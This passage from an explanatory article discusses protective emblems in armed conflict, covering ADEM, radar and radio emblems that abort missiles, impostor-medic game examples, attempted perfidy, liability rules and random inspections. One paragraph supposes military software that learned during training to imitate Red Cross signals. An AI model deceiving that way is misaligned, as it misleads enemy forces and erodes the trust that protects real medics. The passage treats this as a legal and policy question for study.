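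ADEM is still years from becoming a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. Its charter, IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, calls for a list of requirements, then an architecture, then a method for finding and checking emblems. The group planned to hold a final review of the requirements in November 2025, but they were still a draft in July 2026, and the IETF's document list showed no other adopted drafts from the group. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has scheduled its own technical report, ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, for January 2028.

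States would then have to amend an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol. Gisel expects that, as a result, their existing duty to suppress misuse of the red cross would also apply to the digital version. Either step would also largely settle the dispute over whether a digital identifier can count as an emblem.

### An emblem for radar and cameras

ADEM marks computers, so it would not have helped the army identify the false medical convoy. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, propose an emblem that weapons could detect by radar, radio, and optical and thermal cameras. Most of them work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. For a hospital, their system would work like this:

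1. A radar beacon at the hospital broadcasts its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching missile finds its own position by GPS and asks a database whether the code is authentic and belongs to a protected site at that location.
3. The missile sends a radio signal to a tag at the hospital and waits for the reply.
4. If the tag replies, the missile abandons the attack and leaves the area.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, puts the range of such tags at a few meters to several kilometers. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers two kilometers in about six seconds, which leaves little time to turn away. If the missile can't reach the database or the tag, the proposal suggests asking a human.

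The cameras would look for ordinary red crosses and for people whose posture suggests they are wounded or surrendering. Neither version of the proposal reports recognition results. Devitt and colleagues give one example in which a standard image detector found the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. That shows the task is feasible, but one picture isn't enough to estimate how often a detector would miss a cross in smoke or accept a fake one.

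Hinck and colleagues note that people may be more tempted to fake an emblem that automatically stops weapons than a painted one. Human review may not solve this, because an impostor could use the delay to destroy the waiting weapon. Misuse would also be hard to expose, since nobody can photograph a radio signal and a drone's operator may never learn that the signal stopped an attack.

Hinck and colleagues propose a digital certificate that a central authority can revoke, either for a single emblem or for every emblem an offending faction uses. Revoking all of them would penalize cheating much more heavily, but the faction's real hospitals would lose their markings too. They suggest the ICRC as the central authority, a kind of role that D'Cunha and Vignati say no international body should have. Without a central authority, each army would have to decide for itself when to stop trusting an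 enemy's certificates.

An adversary could also jam a real hospital's beacon so that a weapon attacks the hospital. Authentication makes such an attack easier to provoke if the weapon treats a missing signal as permission to fire.

### Protected people without the device

Most protected people will never carry a transmitter. For them, Hinck and colleagues suggest reversing the system by putting radio tags on all portable weapons and sparing anyone without a tag. This would protect a wounded soldier who had dropped a rifle, but an active fighter could get the same protection by removing the tag. It would also require every country and weapons maker to take part.

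Fainchtein and colleagues note that most international medical charities use their own logos, even when they could get permission to use the red cross. Soldiers must still protect such a charity's hospital if they can reasonably tell what it is. The cost of ADEM is unknown, and Stéphane Duguin, who runs a Geneva foundation that works on cyberattacks, told Swissinfo that some organizations may lack the money or skills to adopt it. An organization without ADEM has the same legal protection, but not having it may affect whether an army believes the organization is protected.

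The earlier game of true and false signs illustrates the danger. It had 20 real medics and 30 impostors, and the army attacked eight of the real medics. Suppose 15 of the real medics now get a device that nobody can forge. The army can safely spare those 15, but the remaining signs belong to five real medics and 30 impostors. Because so few of these 35 people are real medics, the army does best by attacking all of them.

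If the impostors then give up until only seven or eight remain, the army goes back to attacking 40% of the vehicles with the ordinary sign, including an average of two of the five real medics without the device. In the long run, the device therefore reduces the number of medics attacked from eight to two, but the five without it are in great danger first. The army could avoid this by inspecting unauthenticated vehicles instead of firing on them. If courts and the public stopped blaming armies for attacking medics who lacked the device, those medics might never become safer.

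### Punishing attempted perfidy

Punishing deceivers raises *c*. In the signs game, doubling a mimic's loss from an army attack reduced the number of real medics attacked from eight to five. But perfidy is a crime only if it leads to death, injury or, in some versions of the law, capture. Corn (2023), a former US Army lawyer, argues in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* that this limit makes no sense and that failed attempts should also be punished, because they too weaken trust in protected status.

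Punishing failed attempts at deception as well as successful ones matters more as systems become harder to fool. Suppose a convicted deceiver loses 100 and each violation of the law has a 1% chance of leading to conviction. If the law punishes only successful deception, a trick that works half the time carries an expected punishment of 0.5. If better defenses lower the trick's success rate to 30%, the expected punishment falls to 0.3. If the law also punishes failed attempts, the expected punishment is 1 in both cases.

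In the earlier break-even example, a penalty on the deployer made the improved system worth attacking, because the adversary expected to gain 2.1 at a cost of 1.5. If that cost includes an expected punishment of 0.3, making attempts a crime raises the total cost to 2.2, just enough to deter the attack.

Prosecutions for perfidy are rare, so the effect may be much smaller. Corn concedes this and puts more hope in making commanders prevent perfidy. There is no trial evidence that the change would deter anyone, but it would let a captor punish attempted perfidy by a prisoner of war, who can't be tried for lawful acts of fighting.

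Corn's proposal still requires proof that the deceiver meant to exploit the enemy's respect for the law to inflict immediate harm. A false medical convoy that the defenders stopped before it released its drones would qualify. One that only carried ammunition probably would not, although it would still violate the separate ban on misusing emblems. A broader definition by Matthew Greer, which Corn cites, would also cover soldiers who raise a flag of truce to escape.

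Intent is harder to prove when software generates the false signals. If programmers set it to copy medical signals, their instructions are good evidence. But if the software learned to imitate the Red Cross during training, as in the earlier example of network defense, perhaps nobody intended the deception. A commander who discovers the imitation and keeps using the software has a much weaker excuse. The law could require commanders to test for such imitation, keep records and switch off any system that does it. Failing to do so would be a lesser offense that didn't require proof of intent to betray anyone's trust.

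Punishing attempted perfidy would do little about someone who tricks a weapon into shooting villagers, because the deceiver isn't inviting the enemy to trust a protected status, as perfidy requires. Kwik's proposal to treat the deceiver as the attacker is more relevant to such cases.

### Penalties for carelessness

A legal defense of reasonable care affects *L*. Under *strict liability*, the deployer pays whenever its system causes harm, while under *negligence* it pays only if it took too little care. A test from the American judge Learned Hand requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

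Suppose an adversary tries to fool a system once, and success would cause 10 units of harm to other people.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Chance of being fooled | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Standard | 1 | 30% | 3 | 4 |
| Advanced | 3 | 20% | 2 | 5 |

A strictly liable deployer bears the total cost, so it chooses the standard safeguards. If a court considers those safeguards reasonable, a deployer under a negligence rule chooses them too, because it then pays 1 instead of 5. Both rules lead to the same level of care, but the adversary's expected reward differs. With *w* = 0.5, a saboteur who wants only to see the deployer pay expects to gain 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 under strict liability and nothing under negligence. If an attempt costs 1, it is worthwhile only under strict liability.

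The defense removes only the legal part of the penalty. If 6 of the 10 units the deployer loses come from a closed airbase or lost customers, the saboteur still expects to gain 0.9. The defense also fails if courts can't tell careful deployers from careless ones, because a saboteur could then hope for a wrong verdict.

Good records would help. Fainchtein and colleagues discuss ways to prove that an emblem was available at the time of an attack and that the attacker checked it. Letting the target record who checked would conflict with the requirement that checks be undetectable, but an army could keep its own records. If it struck a hospital, it could use them to show that it had looked for an emblem and found none.

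A negligence rule gives a deployer less reason to improve robustness once it has met the required standard. Suppose the price of the advanced safeguards falls from 3 to 1.5. They now cost 0.5 more than the standard ones and prevent 1 more unit of harm, so a strictly liable deployer buys them. A deployer protected by the negligence rule has no reason to buy them until the court or regulator raises the standard. In the meantime, adversaries can invent new tricks, and they can tell from a published checklist which ones the deployer doesn't have to guard against.

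The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that negligence can also encourage people to do too much of a risky activity. Suppose using the system is worth 2 to its deployer, standard safeguards cost 1, and the expected harm to others with those safeguards is 3. A deployer with the care defense gains 1 and uses the system, while a strictly liable deployer would expect to lose 2 and would leave it off.

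It therefore makes sense to choose the liability rule according to the likely adversary. Strict liability, as in Britain's reimbursement rule, works better against scammers, who gain nothing from the penalty. A care defense is more useful where saboteurs could provoke the error, for example by tricking a weapon into attacking civilians. If both kinds of adversary are common, regulators could compensate victims from a fund that all deployers pay into, and fine only careless deployers. A saboteur trying to hurt one company would then gain little, though the fund would need protection against false claims.

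### Unpredictable checks

Random checks lower *p* and make failure worse for an impostor, because the impostor may get caught and can't tell in advance which attempts are safe. At the 40% checking rate from the earlier example, an army that met 20 real convoys a day and spent half an hour on each check would delay eight of them by a total of four hours.

A half-hour stop could kill a patient who is bleeding badly. But if the army waved through every convoy that reported an emergency, impostors would report emergencies too. An inspector could instead ride along with the convoy, much as neutral Spanish officers sailed on hospital ships. This avoids the stop but requires enough inspectors and a convoy that can wait for one to board.

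Authentication can reduce the number of checks needed, because an organization caught abusing its certificate has more to lose. The 40% rate applies when an impostor gains 2 if nobody checks and loses 3 if caught. If getting caught also means losing all the organization's certificates, for a total loss of 18, checking 10% is enough. The army would then delay only two of the 20 convoys. It would still have to check those two, because a valid certificate that nobody ever checked would be very valuable to a thief or a corrupt official.

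The army can announce the overall rate of checks, which deters impostors, but it has to keep each choice secret until the convoy can no longer turn back. Software could draw the convoys at random and record each draw, so that a hurried commander couldn't skip a check unnoticed. The army could also vary how it checks, as with the randomized classifiers described earlier. An impostor who had learned to fool the thermal camera might then face a radio query or a human inspector.

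Checking an impostor in time is much harder when it is already close. A check at the defenders' gate would have come too late to stop the false convoy's drones. An unarmed drone could inspect the vehicles while they were still several kilometers away, but it might not be able to see inside them. Defenders who regularly face this problem may have to move the checkpoint farther out, which makes real medics' journeys longer too.

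Some checks for false signals could break the law they are meant to support. D'Cunha and Vignati explain that armies must not interfere with medical services' work, and that breaking into the ICRC's databases is a violation even without a physical attack. An army that secretly searched a hospital's server for military software would probably violate the same rule. A neutral inspector could examine the server with the hospital's permission, but both sides would have to agree on the inspector, and the hospital would have to give an outsider access to a server that holds patients' records.
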